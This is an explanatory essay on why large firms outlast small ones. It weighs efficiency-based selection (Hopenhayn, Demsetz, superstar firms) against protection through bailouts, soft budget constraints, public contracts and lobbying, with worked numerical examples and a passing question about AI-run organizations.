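# How bailouts, political connections and market power help large firms survive, and whether AI-run organizations could do the same

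## How firms survive or fail, and what counts as protection

Large firms close far less often than small ones. Some economists argue that large firms last because they get more output from the same inputs. In the standard models of this kind, a firm leaves the market once its productivity falls below a cutoff, while more productive firms grow. Others point to governments that rescue large firms, lenders who count on a rescue, politicians who steer business to firms they know, and markets that rivals cannot easily enter. Economists say a firm has a soft budget constraint when it expects someone else to cover its losses, which gives it less reason to avoid them. Both explanations can apply to the same firm, and much of the research on firm survival is about how much each contributes.

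*Business Exit During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Crane, Decker and colleagues, 2022) notes that firm closures generally raise an economy's productivity, because more productive newcomers replace the firms that leave. Protection that keeps weak firms in business slows this replacement and can therefore slow growth. AI-run organizations, meaning firms or other bodies in which AI systems make most of the decisions, might in principle seek the same protection.

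### Size and survival

Spain's national statistics office, INE (2025), found that 10.2% of businesses without employees closed in 2023, compared with 6.0% of those with one to four employees, 1.8% of those with five to nine, and 0.6% of those with ten or more. If these rates stayed constant, about 34% of businesses without employees would still exist after ten years, and about 94% of those with ten or more employees would.

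In US census data running to 2018, Crane and colleagues found that death rates fall with each step in firm size, up to the top class of 500 or more employees. About 7.5% of US firms, or some 400,000, closed each year between 2015 and 2018, but they held only about 2% of employment. An older US table, *Employer Firm Births and Deaths by Employment Size of Firm, 1989-2005*, lists 565,745 firm deaths for 2004–2005, only 263 of them among firms with 500 or more employees.

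Large firms do shrink, though. From 1992 to early 2025, firms with 1,000 or more employees accounted for 21.8% of the jobs lost at firms that cut staff but only 0.6% of the jobs lost at firms that closed, according to *Average percentage share of gross job gains and gross job losses* from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). A large firm in trouble tends to cut jobs and close sites but survive in some form.

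Among US firms with fewer than five employees, more than 20% of the newest closed within a year, compared with well below 10% of those at least ten years old, according to Crane and colleagues. Few firms start large, so a raw comparison of large and small firms is partly a comparison of old and young ones.

### Exit and the hazard rate

*Exit* means the end of a firm through bankruptcy or closure. A firm that closes one shop and keeps another has not exited. Bankruptcy proceedings alone do not count as exit either. General Motors went through them in 2009, and its business continued.

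Takeovers are harder to classify. A buyer may want a thriving firm or may pick up a dying one cheaply, and the firm's legal end looks the same either way. The Census Bureau's *BDS FAQ*, a guide to the main US data on firm births and deaths, defines a firm's death as the firm and all its locations ceasing operations, which excludes mergers. *Procuring Survival* (Cappelletti and Giuffrida, 2021), a study of about 1.1 million Italian companies, also sets mergers aside. This choice probably makes large firms look a little safer than they are, since a failing firm with useful factories or a known brand is more likely to find a buyer than a failing corner shop.

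The *hazard rate* is the chance that a firm still alive at the start of a year exits during that year. According to INE, 77.8% of businesses born in 2020 were alive after one year, 63.0% after two, and 53.6% after three. The hazard in the first year was therefore 22.2%. In the second year 14.8% of the original group closed, but only 77.8% were still alive when the year began, so the hazard was 14.8/77.8, or 19.0%. In the third year it was 9.4/63.0, or 14.9%. The hazard falls as the group ages, at least partly because the weakest businesses have already closed.

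### How to read a survival regression

To estimate how a trait such as size changes the hazard, researchers use a survival regression. A common kind, the Cox model, has this form:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is a baseline hazard that all firms share and that may rise or fall over time. Each $x$ is a trait of the firm, and each $\beta$ is a coefficient the researcher estimates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so $\beta$ is the change in the log of the hazard when $x$ goes up by one.

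Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the exit rate changes. A coefficient of -0.1 gives $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$, or about 10% fewer exits a year. A firm with a 6% yearly chance of exit would then have a chance of about 5.4%. The reduction is about a tenth of the existing risk, not ten percentage points, so the same coefficient removes only about 0.06 percentage points for a firm whose risk was 0.6%. (Strictly, the model describes a continuous rate and not a yearly chance, but the two are nearly equal at rates this low.)

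A coefficient of -0.1 can be read as "10% fewer", but this shortcut works only for small coefficients. Cappelletti and Giuffrida estimated a coefficient of -0.740 for winning a public contract, which means the hazard of exit is about 52% lower, not 74%, because $e^{-0.740}$ is 0.477. (The note under their table calls the entries hazard ratios, but a hazard ratio is $e^{\beta}$ and cannot be negative.) How to read a coefficient also depends on the unit of the trait. The coefficient for winning a contract compares winners with everyone else, but if the trait is the logarithm of employment, one unit means about 2.7 times as many workers.

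### Forms of protection

A *bailout* is a transfer, loan, guarantee or share purchase that a government uses to keep a troubled firm from failing. In 2008 and 2009 the US Treasury put roughly $50 billion into General Motors and ended up with a majority of its shares.

An *implicit guarantee* is an unwritten expectation among lenders that the state will cover a firm's debts. It lets the firm borrow more cheaply even before any trouble arises. Before 2008, investors lent to the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at rates close to the government's own, although no law obliged the government to repay them. The government did rescue both companies in September 2008. Such companies are called *too big to fail* because their failure would do so much damage that people expect a government to prevent it.

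A *political connection* is a tie between a firm and an officeholder, such as a politician on its staff, on its board or among its owners. One early study described in *Politics and Finance*, a review of the research on such ties by Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025), found that Indonesian firms close to the dictator Suharto lost stock-market value when rumors spread that his health was failing. Researchers also count campaign contributions, a shared home town or former officials on the payroll, so two papers on "connected firms" may cover quite different firms.

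*Lobbying* is paid effort to influence laws, regulators or public spending, and it requires no personal tie. Spending on lobbying the US federal government rose from $2.7 billion in 2000 to $4.4 billion in 2024, according to figures Akey and colleagues take from the transparency group OpenSecrets.

*Public contracts* are sales to the government. In Italy, about 140,000 companies won such contracts between 2008 and 2018, worth €156 billion a year, or 8–9% of the country's GDP. Most of this is ordinary business. Contracts become protection when a firm wins them through favoritism, or when they keep a firm in business that would otherwise have lost to better competitors.

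*Market power* is the ability to keep prices above cost because rivals cannot easily compete. It gives a firm *rent*, income above what it needs to stay in business, which cushions it in bad years. In 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in web search, in part by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default.

Market power is the hardest of these to classify as protection, because a firm can also gain it with a better product. *Entrenchment* is a narrower term for survival through political protection or blocked competition, without better or cheaper products. *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders* (Calligaris, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same word for one of its three measures of dynamism at the top of a market, which it applies to 15 European countries between 2000 and 2019. A firm could stay on top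 because of its products or because it is protected, so long leadership alone is not evidence of entrenchment in the narrower sense.

### Why size, efficiency and protection are hard to tell apart

Large firms are more productive on average. In 2024, firms with fewer than 250 workers had 65% of the labor productivity of larger firms, averaged over the 33 countries in the OECD's *Labour productivity patterns across firm sizes*. The figure ranged from 30% in Ireland, where many multinationals operate, to 98% in Switzerland. A researcher who compared firm exits by size alone would therefore attribute some survival that was due to productivity to size, or to the protection that comes with it.

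Within an industry, however, differences among firms of similar size account for around 95% of the variation in labor productivity. The OECD also found that the least productive quarter of firms with 250 or more workers are less productive than the median firm with 20 to 49. High productivity therefore does not obviously explain the survival of many large firms. Some may be having a few bad years or living off savings, and some may have protection.

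The 65% figure is based on turnover per worker, which can make market power look like efficiency. A firm that charges high prices because it has no serious rivals will have high turnover per worker without producing more.

Large firms also find it easier to get help from the state. A lobbyist, or a department that knows the tender rules, costs about the same whatever the firm's size, and a large firm can spread that cost over more sales. Italian companies that won public contracts had 47 workers on average, against 9 at other companies, and were about four years older, but their total factor productivity, which accounts for all inputs and not just labor, was similar. The failure of a large firm also does more damage, which gives the state more reason to rescue it. Closing a ten-person workshop hurts ten households, while closing a carmaker hurts its suppliers and whole towns, and the failure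 of a big bank may cause other banks to fail.

Growth, political connections and survival can each affect the others. Contracts help a firm grow, growth makes it interesting to politicians, and a long life gives time for both. Firms close to ruin may also lobby hardest, which would make lobbying look useless or even harmful. Exits are also rare. INE counted 1,126 in 2023 among the 173,506 Spanish businesses with ten or more employees, and very large firms exit so rarely that chance can outweigh any real difference in a comparison.

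### Two ways to separate them

In a *matched comparison*, a researcher pairs each protected firm with one or more unprotected firms that resembled it in industry, size, age and profits before the protection began, then counts exits in both groups. Suppose 30 of 1,000 connected firms exit within five years, compared with 50 of their 1,000 matches. The connected firms exited 40% less often, and neither size nor industry can be the reason, because the two groups are alike in both. When there are many traits to match on, researchers often use them to estimate each firm's probability of having a connection, called the propensity score, and match firms on that score.

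A regression with control variables follows the same logic. In the Italian data, contract winners had a hazard about 70% lower than that of other companies before Cappelletti and Giuffrida controlled for firm size, productivity and age, and 52% lower afterwards. A good part of the apparent benefit came from the kind of firm that wins contracts.

The difference that remains after matching may still not be the effect of the contracts, because firms can't be matched on unmeasured traits. Well-managed or politically connected firms may win more tenders and also survive longer, which would make contracts look more protective than they are. Contracts could also look less protective than they are. Cappelletti and Giuffrida point out that a firm facing bankruptcy may bid aggressively to try to save itself, so some winners may already have been close to exit.

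A *regression discontinuity* gets around much of this by comparing firms just on either side of a cutoff that decides who gets help. Firms that narrowly won and firms that narrowly lost should be alike in everything else, including unmeasured traits. Cappelletti and Giuffrida used this method on Italian public works auctions held between 2012 and 2017. Each bidder submitted a sealed discount on a price set by the public agency, and in the simplest format the largest discount won. For each auction, Cappelletti and Giuffrida set the runner-up's bid at zero and scored the other bids by their distance from it, so that winners had positive scores. They kept only the top three bidders whose bids were within five percentage points of the runner-up's. They then fitted one curve to the survival of the losers and another to that of the winners, and took the jump between the curves at zero as the effect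 of winning.

Winning a contract lowered the share of firms that had exited after 36 months from 3.9% to 1.2%, a drop of about 70%, although the median contract lasted only about eight months. The abstract of the 2021 draft describes this as a 70% higher survival rate, but survival rose only from 96.1% to 98.8%. In the journal version, also titled *Procuring Survival*, Cappelletti, Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2024) also find that the boost to survival outlasts the contract.

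The design depends on bidders being unable to choose which side of the cutoff they land on, so a cartel that picks the winner in advance would invalidate it. Cappelletti and Giuffrida checked that winners and narrow losers had similar revenue, workforce, productivity, debt and earlier public work in the year before the auction, and found no sign that collusion explained the result.

A more serious limit is that the estimate applies only to firms near the cutoff, and the winners in this sample had 29 workers on average. Close elections provide another cutoff. Akey and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Akey of firms tied to candidates who narrowly won or lost seats in the US Congress. Firms tied to the winners gained in stock-market value and sales. But those gains do not show that the firms were more likely to survive, and bank rescues have no narrow loser to compare with the rescued bank.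 For the largest firms, researchers mostly have to rely on matched comparisons, which do not account for unmeasured differences between firms.

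## The view that large firms survive because they are more efficient

Economists who hold the efficiency view think that large firms outlast small ones mostly because they are better run. On this view, large firms grew because they found a cheaper way to make something, or made something people liked more, and customers switched to them. They survive because they still have that advantage.

### The cutoff rule

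The standard formal version of this view is Hopenhayn's *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium* (1992). Hopenhayn wanted to explain why so many firms enter and leave an industry even when the industry as a whole is stable. In US manufacturing at the time, more than 40% of firms and about a third of jobs disappeared over a five-year period, and new ones took their place.

In the model, firms make the same product and take its price as given. Each firm has a productivity level, $\varphi$, which changes from year to year partly by chance, although a firm that is productive this year is more likely to be productive next year. Each firm also pays a fixed cost every year, however much it produces. This cost can include the firm's outside option, meaning what its resources could earn elsewhere, such as the salary its manager could get at another company. The value of a firm is then

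$$v(\varphi) = \pi(\varphi) + \beta \max\{0,\; E[v(\varphi') \mid \varphi]\}$$

Here $\pi(\varphi)$ is this year's profit after the fixed cost, $\beta$ is the value today of a dollar next year, and $\varphi'$ is next year's productivity, which is still unknown. The second term is the owner's choice between closing and getting zero, or staying open and getting the firm's average value from next year on. Higher productivity means both more profit now and better prospects, so the owner closes if productivity is below a single cutoff and stays open if it is above.

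Suppose a bakery costs $60,000 a year in rent and upkeep, and its owner could earn $40,000 working for someone else, so its fixed cost is $100,000. Let its operating profit (sales minus flour and wages) be $100,000 × $\varphi^2$, where $\varphi$ is its productivity. Productivity is squared because a more productive bakery earns more on each loaf and also bakes more loaves. At a productivity of 1, the bakery breaks even. At 0.9, its operating profit is $81,000, so it loses $19,000 a year.

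At a productivity of 0.9, the bakery loses $19,000 a year, but the owner may still do better to stay open. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that productivity rises permanently to 1.1, where the bakery makes $21,000 a year, and a 90% chance that nothing changes. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, a permanent profit of $21,000 a year is worth $210,000. The expected gain from staying open another year is 0.1 × $210,000 = $21,000, and the expected loss is 0.9 × $19,000 = $17,100, so the owner stays open. At a productivity of 0.8, the yearly loss is $36,000 and the expected loss is $32,400, so the owner closes. The cutoff is the productivity at which the expected gain and loss are equal, about 0.88 in this example.

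A firm can lose money for years and stay open without protection, as long as its prospects are good enough. The cutoff also depends on factors unrelated to how well the firm bakes. A $10,000 increase in the owner's outside salary would raise the cutoff to about 0.99, while a subsidy of $10,000 a year would lower it to about 0.75.

More productive firms also hire more workers, so the large firms in this model are the furthest above the cutoff and usually fall to it only after a lot of bad luck. New firms pay an entry cost before they learn how productive they are, and they keep entering until the expected profit no longer exceeds that cost. Their entry holds the price down, which makes it hard for weak firms to survive. Hopenhayn notes that the outcome maximizes total surplus, the value of the product to buyers minus all the costs of supplying it. A government that kept a firm open below the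 cutoff would therefore make society as a whole poorer in this model.

In an earlier model by Jovanovic (1982), selection happens as firms learn how efficient they are. A new firm does not know this at first, but finds out from its own results and leaves the market if they are bad enough. That would help explain why the youngest firms close much more often than old ones.

In Hopenhayn's model, firms cannot set their own prices or get help from a government. The model therefore shows that efficiency alone could make large firms live longer. To find out how much of the actual gap in survival between large and small firms is due to efficiency, economists need evidence from markets where large firms have some control over prices.

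### Concentration as a result of efficiency

Economists in the tradition of Joe Bain, who wrote in the 1950s, observed that profits tended to be high in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales. They inferred that barriers kept rivals out and that the few firms inside colluded, openly or tacitly. In *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy*, Demsetz (1973) proposed that a firm's success could instead cause the concentration. If a firm finds a cheaper method or makes a better product, its profits rise because its costs fall or it can charge more (Essential Scholars, 2023). The firm then expands, which makes the industry more concentrated without any collusion.

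If large firms earn more because they collude to raise prices, small firms in the same industry should earn more too, since they can also charge the higher prices. If large firms earn more because they are more efficient, only they should benefit. Demsetz found that large firms were more profitable in concentrated industries than in unconcentrated ones, but small firms were not.

Peltzman (1977), in *The Gains and Losses From Industrial Concentration*, tried to measure how much of the link between concentration and profits came from lower costs and how much from higher prices. Both contributed, but the cost effect was so much larger that Peltzman doubted the value of any general legal rule against concentration. Holders of the efficiency view argue that a government that treats size as a sign of wrongdoing may punish the firms that serve customers best.

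Demsetz's test can miss collusion, since small firms may have such high costs that even a collusive price barely keeps them going. It is also a poor test for political protection. It can distinguish one firm's advantage from an advantage the whole industry shares, but a government contract or a friendly regulator may benefit one firm alone. A large firm could therefore be profitable while its small rivals are not, whether its advantage is better machines or good connections.

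### Superstar firms

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) present the best-known recent version of the efficiency view in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. They argue that globalization and easier price comparison have made buyers more sensitive to price and quality. In their model, this causes firms with high costs to shrink or exit, and sales move to the most productive firms, the "superstars". Network effects, or software that is expensive to build but cheap to extend to another store, could have a similar result. One of their examples is Walmart's investment in tracking its supplies, which a smaller retailer could hardly have afforded.

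US Economic Census data from 1982 to 2012 cover 676 industries in six sectors that account for about 80% of employment and GDP. In all six sectors, the four largest firms in an industry gained market share on average. The gain per five years ranged from 0.75 percentage points in services to 2.34 in retail. Very large firms, those with over 5,000 workers, accounted for 34% of US employment in 2016, up from 28% in 1987.

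Much of their evidence concerns the labor share, the part of the value a firm adds that goes to its workers. Superstars charge prices well above their costs, so wages take up a smaller part of what they earn. If superstars gain market share, the labor share of the whole economy falls, even if the typical firm's labor share doesn't change. This is close to what happened in US manufacturing, where the payroll share of value added fell by 16.1 points between 1982 and 2012. Shifts in market share among surviving firms account for 13.2 of those points, and a decline at the average surviving firm for only 2.9. Firms that closed lowered the labor share by 5.1 points and new firms raised it by 5.2, so the two effects nearly canceled out.

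If this is selection, most of its net effect came from some survivors growing faster than others. That fits the tendency of large firms in trouble to shrink and only rarely close. The superstar account therefore explains which firms become large better than it explains how long they last. Autor and colleagues point out that a concentrated industry need not have the same leader for long, because one dominant firm could quickly replace another.

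Autor and colleagues acknowledge that large firms protected by barriers to entry could also have high prices and a low labor share. They doubt that weaker competition is the main cause, because the industries that became more concentrated also had faster productivity growth and more innovation, and because trends were similar in Europe, where competition authorities had been tougher on large firms. They call their assessment partial and say weak competition may matter in some industries, such as healthcare.

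The evidence on productivity growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that complacent monopolists took over most of these industries. But this evidence covers whole industries, and an industry can become more productive while one of its old leaders survives on favors. A firm could also win its position by being efficient and later protect it by other means.

### Selection on profitability or on productivity

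An owner who follows the cutoff rule decides whether to close the firm based on its profit. In Hopenhayn's model, every firm gets the same price, so the more productive firm is always more profitable. When prices differ between firms, a more productive firm can be less profitable and close while a less productive one stays open.

Suppose two concrete plants each spend $11,000 on the same inputs. One makes 120 tons and sells them at $90 a ton, for $10,800. The other makes 100 tons and sells them at $115 a ton, for $11,500. The first plant gets 20% more concrete from the same inputs but loses $200, while the second earns a profit of $500. A researcher with data on dollar sales but not on tons would conclude that the second plant is about 6% more productive. If one of them closes, it will probably be the first, and the closure will look like evidence that the market removes inefficient firms.

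Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries where they could observe each producer's quantities and prices separately. They distinguished physical productivity (output per unit of input) from revenue productivity (physical productivity multiplied by price). Producers with high physical productivity tended to charge less, presumably because their costs were lower, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge more.

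They found that survival depends on both technical efficiency and demand. Earlier studies had mixed the two and so understated the effect of each. This partly supports the efficiency view, because being good at production protects a firm more than economists had thought. But it also means that firms survive by being profitable, and productivity is only one way to be profitable. The higher price in the example could come from better concrete or a plant closer to the building sites. It could also come from the lack of a nearby rival, or from a mayor who buys from a friend.

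Young producers also charge lower prices than established ones, so measuring output in dollars makes them look less productive relative to older firms than they are. A follow-up paper, *The Slow Growth of New Plants* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2016), examined why new plants are so much smaller than established ones and take so long to catch up. It found that, even for commodity-like products, the reason was weaker demand, not lower productivity, and it modeled growth as the slow build-up of demand.

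Old firms are large partly because they have accumulated customers, and it isn't clear whether this counts as efficiency. Customers who return because the supplier is reliable are getting value for their money, but those who return because switching is a nuisance may not be. Sales figures look the same in both cases, so neither a firm's size nor its long life is enough to show that it is efficient.

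### Does exit still track productivity?

If the efficiency view is right, bailouts, contracts and connections should add little to the chance of survival among equally productive firms. Their coefficients should be close to zero in a survival regression that controls for productivity. Few firms should be both unproductive and protected. Less productive firms should also be more likely to exit, in recessions as well as in good years.

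The Italian contract data from Cappelletti and Giuffrida are some evidence against the first prediction, because companies that won public contracts exited much less often than others of similar productivity. A defender of the efficiency view could fairly reply that a public contract is just demand, which Foster and colleagues would expect to help firms survive. But this makes the efficiency view much weaker. If demand from any source counts, the view claims only that profitable firms survive, which its critics also accept.

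The OECD's figures suggest that large firms with low labor productivity are not rare, but they do not show how many of those firms are protected.

Recent studies mostly agree that productivity still affects which firms exit, but it is not the only factor. D'Costa and Holl (2025) used data on Spanish firms from 2011 to 2022 and found that firms closer to the productivity frontier of their industry were more likely to survive. Firms in places with good access to large markets exited at higher levels of productivity than firms elsewhere, as the cutoff rule implies if competition is tougher in those places. This difference narrowed during the COVID-19 crisis.

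A sudden crisis may also change which firms are at risk. Pandit and Stratton (2026), in *Relative Productivity and SME Closure During COVID-19*, accept that less productive firms generally fail more often, but argue that high productivity can involve trade-offs that make a firm more fragile when a shock arrives. A hypothetical example is a factory that does very well with no spare stock or idle staff until its supplier shuts down.

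Debt can also force a firm to close even when it is productive enough to continue. Bornstein and Castillo-Martinez (2026), in *Firm Exit and Financial Frictions*, estimated the link between debt and exit in confidential US census data and used it to build a model of the economy. In the model, 9.3% of firms exit, but only 5.0% would without financial frictions (obstacles that make it hard for even sound firms to borrow). These frictions therefore cause nearly half of the exits in the model. The result depends on the model, but if it is even roughly right, many of the firms that close would survive in an efficient market.

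The clearest evidence against the efficiency view comes from Britain after the 2008 financial crisis. A study summarized by AIM, a business school in the Philippines, found that highly productive firms exited while less productive ones entered and survived. Firms with more debt relative to their assets were more likely to survive because banks continued to treat them leniently. The pattern may be specific to a banking crisis, but for a while this leniency was enough to reverse the usual tendency for less productive firms to exit.

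Because large firms rarely exit, it may matter more whether productive firms still grow at the expense of others. Using data they collected from 19 European countries, Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025) found in *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* that the movement of jobs between firms has declined in every country since 2000, across most sectors and size classes. Firms also adjust their employment less than they used to when their productivity changes. A large firm that becomes less productive than its rivals may therefore shrink relative to them more slowly than it once would have.

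## The view that protection keeps large firms alive

Economists who think protection keeps large firms alive accept that a firm closes when it no longer pays to stay open, but they doubt that efficiency is the main reason it pays large firms to do so. Taxpayers or lenders may bear part of a large firm's losses, or the law may keep cheaper rivals away. These economists have to explain why anyone would provide such help, and why large firms would get more of it than small ones.

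### A subsidy in the cutoff rule

Hopenhayn's cutoff rule needs only one more term. If a firm gets $s$ dollars of help each year, its value is

$$v(\varphi) = \pi(\varphi) + s + \beta \max\{0,\; E[v(\varphi') \mid \varphi]\}$$

The help makes the firm more valuable at every level of productivity, so the cutoff falls. In the bakery example, $10,000 a year lowered it from about 0.88 to about 0.75.

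A mayor might give this subsidy to a bakery with a productivity of 0.78 and nothing to one with a productivity of 0.85. The better bakery loses $27,750 a year. Its expected loss from staying open another year is 90% of that, or $24,975, and its expected gain is $21,000, so its owner closes it. The worse bakery loses $29,160 a year after the subsidy, so its expected loss is $26,244. But the subsidy would continue if its productivity rose, which raises its expected gain to $31,000, so it stays open.

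Unlike this subsidy, a bailout is paid only when the firm is in trouble, and perhaps not even then. But the expectation of a bailout can itself keep a firm open. If an owner sees a 50% chance that the town will pay $20,000 toward a year's loss, the cutoff falls to about 0.82. A bakery at 0.83 would then stay open for another year, even if the town ended up paying nothing.

### The soft budget constraint

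The Hungarian economist János Kornai first described the soft budget constraint in 1976. In socialist economies, firms learned that the state would cover their losses and paid little attention to profit. But the idea applies more widely, and in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (2014) criticized those who limit it to the rescue of loss-making socialist firms.

Most early explanations were political, such as a government's fear of unemployment. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), Dewatripont and Maskin showed that a lender who cares only about money can have the same problem. The following example uses invented numbers and the simpler version of their model from Maskin's *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (1996).

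A bank lends to entrepreneurs whose projects are either fast or slow. The entrepreneurs know which kind they have, but the bank finds out only after lending. A fast project needs $10 million and pays $13 million after a year. A slow project needs $10 million in each of two years, then pays $30 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Its chance of success is 60% if the bank supervises it closely, which costs $5 million, and 30% otherwise. With close supervision, a slow project returns 0.6 × $30 million − $5 million = $13 million on average, for $20 million in loans. The bank collects all the returns, but an entrepreneur gains reputation worth $1 million from a finished project and loses $1 million if the bank closes it.

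| Outcome | Bank ($ million) | Entrepreneur ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast project | +3 | +1 |
| Slow project, closed after one year | −10 | −1 |
| Slow project, refinanced and finished | −7 | +1 |

The bank would never knowingly start a slow project. After a year, however, the first $10 million is gone whatever the bank does. Another $10 million brings back $13 million, so the bank loses less by finishing the project than by closing it. It could threaten to close every slow project, but entrepreneurs with slow projects can work out that it would not want to, and they apply anyway. If 80 of 100 applicants have fast projects, the bank earns 80 × $3 million − 20 × $7 million = $100 million. If the entrepreneurs with slow projects believed the threat, they would stay away and the bank would earn $240 million.

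The result changes if two banks have $10 million each. The first bank has no money left for a second loan, so the entrepreneur has to ask the second bank, which cannot see how closely the first one supervises. If the second bank expects close supervision, it will ask for $16.7 million when the project succeeds, which leaves $13.3 million for the first. Close supervision costs the first bank $5 million but raises its chance of getting that $13.3 million by only 30 percentage points, which is worth $4 million. The first bank therefore does not supervise closely, and the second bank, foreseeing this, expects the project to return only $9 million and refuses to lend. Entrepreneurs with slow projects expect to be closed down, so they don't apply.

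Dewatripont and Maskin concluded that spreading credit among many lenders can harden budget constraints, but can also discourage good projects that are slow to pay off.

A government is likely to find it even harder than a single bank to refuse refinancing. If the second loan returned only $9 million, a bank would close the project, but a government that also counted $3 million in benefits to workers would finish it. The outcome also depends on who takes part in the decision. Maskin describes a model by Li in which refinancing goes ahead if either the bank or the entrepreneur wants it. At a return of $9 million, refinancing costs the bank $1 million, but it would have to pay the entrepreneur $2 million to agree to closure, so it refinances. A firm with a friend in the ministry may have a similar power to block closure.

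Maskin concedes that these models assume, without explaining why, that a lender cannot build a reputation for toughness. In the example, closing all 20 slow projects would cost the bank an extra $60 million once. If that made its threat to close slow projects believable, the bank would earn an extra $140 million in every later round, so a patient lender should do it. This may be why governments can be tough with small firms, which fail often. Very large firms rarely fail, and a minister who lets one fail may leave office before the reputation is useful.

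### When a government rescues a firm

The too-big-to-fail problem can be written as a simple rule. A government that wants to limit harm rescues a firm when

$$D > C$$

where $D$ is the damage that the firm's failure would do to others and $C$ is the cost of the rescue. This cost includes any money the government does not get back, the harm done by raising taxes, and the encouragement to other firms to take risks.

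The rule favors large firms if part of the cost of a rescue is fixed or if damage grows faster than firm size, but not if damage and cost both double whenever a firm doubles in size. Suppose a failure does $50,000 of damage per worker, and a rescue costs $30,000 per worker plus $20 million for legislation and negotiation. The government then rescues a firm with $n$ workers when 50,000$n$ is greater than 20,000,000 + 30,000$n$, that is, when the firm has more than 1,000 workers.

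This gives firms a reason to grow even if growth makes them no better at what they do. The failure of a firm with 600 workers would do $30 million of damage, and a rescue would cost $38 million, so the government lets it fail. If two such firms merge, the failure of the merged firm would do $60 million of damage and a rescue would cost $56 million, so the government rescues it.

A firm can also become worth rescuing because of its ties to other firms. If the failure of a 600-worker firm would bring down a 400-worker firm that had lent it money, the damage would be $50 million, while rescuing the first firm would still cost $38 million. If two unconnected 600-worker firms got into trouble in the same month, and one law could rescue both, the damage and the cost would be the same as for the merger. A firm may therefore be safer if it takes the same risks as its rivals.

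Lenders can make these calculations too, and an implicit guarantee lets the firm borrow more cheaply, which helps it grow further. Economists have tried to measure this discount for big banks.

A monopolist may even gain by staying inefficient, as in a model by Segal that Maskin describes. Suppose a monopolist would earn $10 million a year with better machines and lose $5 million without them, but society would gain $40 million from its product even with the old machines. The government would then pay to keep the firm producing. If the firm can bargain for half of the $40 million, it ends up with $15 million, which is more than it would earn by investing. This doesn't work in an industry with many producers, because the government needs only some of them to survive, and a firm that stays weak can't count on being one of those it subsidizes.

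Efficiency still matters under this rule, because a sound firm is more likely to repay a rescue loan, which lowers $C$. If two firms' failures would do equal damage, the government should prefer to save the sounder one. But a weak firm with many creditors may get help when a sound firm with few creditors does not.

### Protection that firms seek

In these examples, the government is trying to limit harm, and none of this requires lobbying or corruption. But George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries seek regulation and usually get it on terms that benefit them. The state can coerce, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its products, or fix prices.

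Stigler argued that the US oil industry wanted import quotas rather than cash because refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm it attracted. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. In Hopenhayn's model, too, new firms would soon compete away a subsidy open to all, because firms keep entering as long as they expect a profit.

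Industries with enough political power therefore try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railroads.

Stigler also tested the theory on truck weight limits across the states in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers had more trucks and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, for which trucks competed less well. States with better roads also had looser limits, but that would be expected if they were just protecting their highways. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and nurses, gave weak results that Stigler called "not robust".

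Stigler's explanation of why voters don't stop this protection comes from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). Suppose a rule costs 50 million households $4 a year each, or $200 million in total, and earns producers $120 million. No household will spend an afternoon fighting over $4. If there are four equal producers, each gains $30 million and could pay for a $10 million lobbying campaign alone. With 4,000 producers, each gains $30,000 whether or not it contributes, so most will leave the lobbying to others.

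Small groups organize more easily, but their members may not share the cost fairly. A large producer may gain so much from a rule that it pays for most of the campaign for it, while smaller producers benefit for free. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small" in his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008).

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson applied the idea to whole countries. According to Prospect's *Good government*, he argued that stable democracies suffer from "institutional sclerosis" because their lobbies enforce inefficient transfers, and that Germany and Japan grew fast after the Second World War partly because they had to rebuild their institutions. If Olson was right, old firms in stable countries may have survived partly because their lobbies won them protection. But the war also destroyed factories and changed governments in both countries,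 so their recoveries cannot show how much the lobbies mattered.

### Enterprise and political power

Olson and Stigler mostly wrote about groups, while William Baumol asked what ambitious individuals do when politics pays better than production. He argued in *Entrepreneurship* (1990) that the supply of enterprising people matters less than where they put their effort. An entrepreneur might use ingenuity to invent a better machine, which adds to what the economy produces, or to find an unused legal trick that only diverts other people's income.

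The choice depends on the "rules of the game", which determine how well each activity pays. In ancient Rome, a man of rank could respectably get rich from land, moneylending or public office, but not from industry or trade, which were left mostly to freed slaves. Cicero, whom historians regard as an honest governor, made 2.2 million sesterces from a term in the province of Cilicia, more than three times what he considered enough for a year of luxury.

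Baumol used such cases to explain why Rome made little practical use of inventions it already had. He did not consider the historical evidence conclusive, and the cases can't rule out other causes. Applied to firms, his argument implies that a well-run company may use its talent either to improve products or to seek protection, so a firm could have both good management and political favors.

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), Luigi Zingales described how wealth and political influence can reinforce each other. A firm with market power has money to spend on influence, which it can use to keep rivals out and protect its market power. Zingales called this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

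The circle can shrink as well as grow. If a firm spends a quarter of its rent on influence each year, its rent falls by a quarter annually when each dollar spent brings in $3 of rent the next year, and grows by a quarter when each dollar brings in $5. Zingales argues that the danger depends partly on conditions outside the market, such as campaign finance laws, the independence of the courts and the state of the press.

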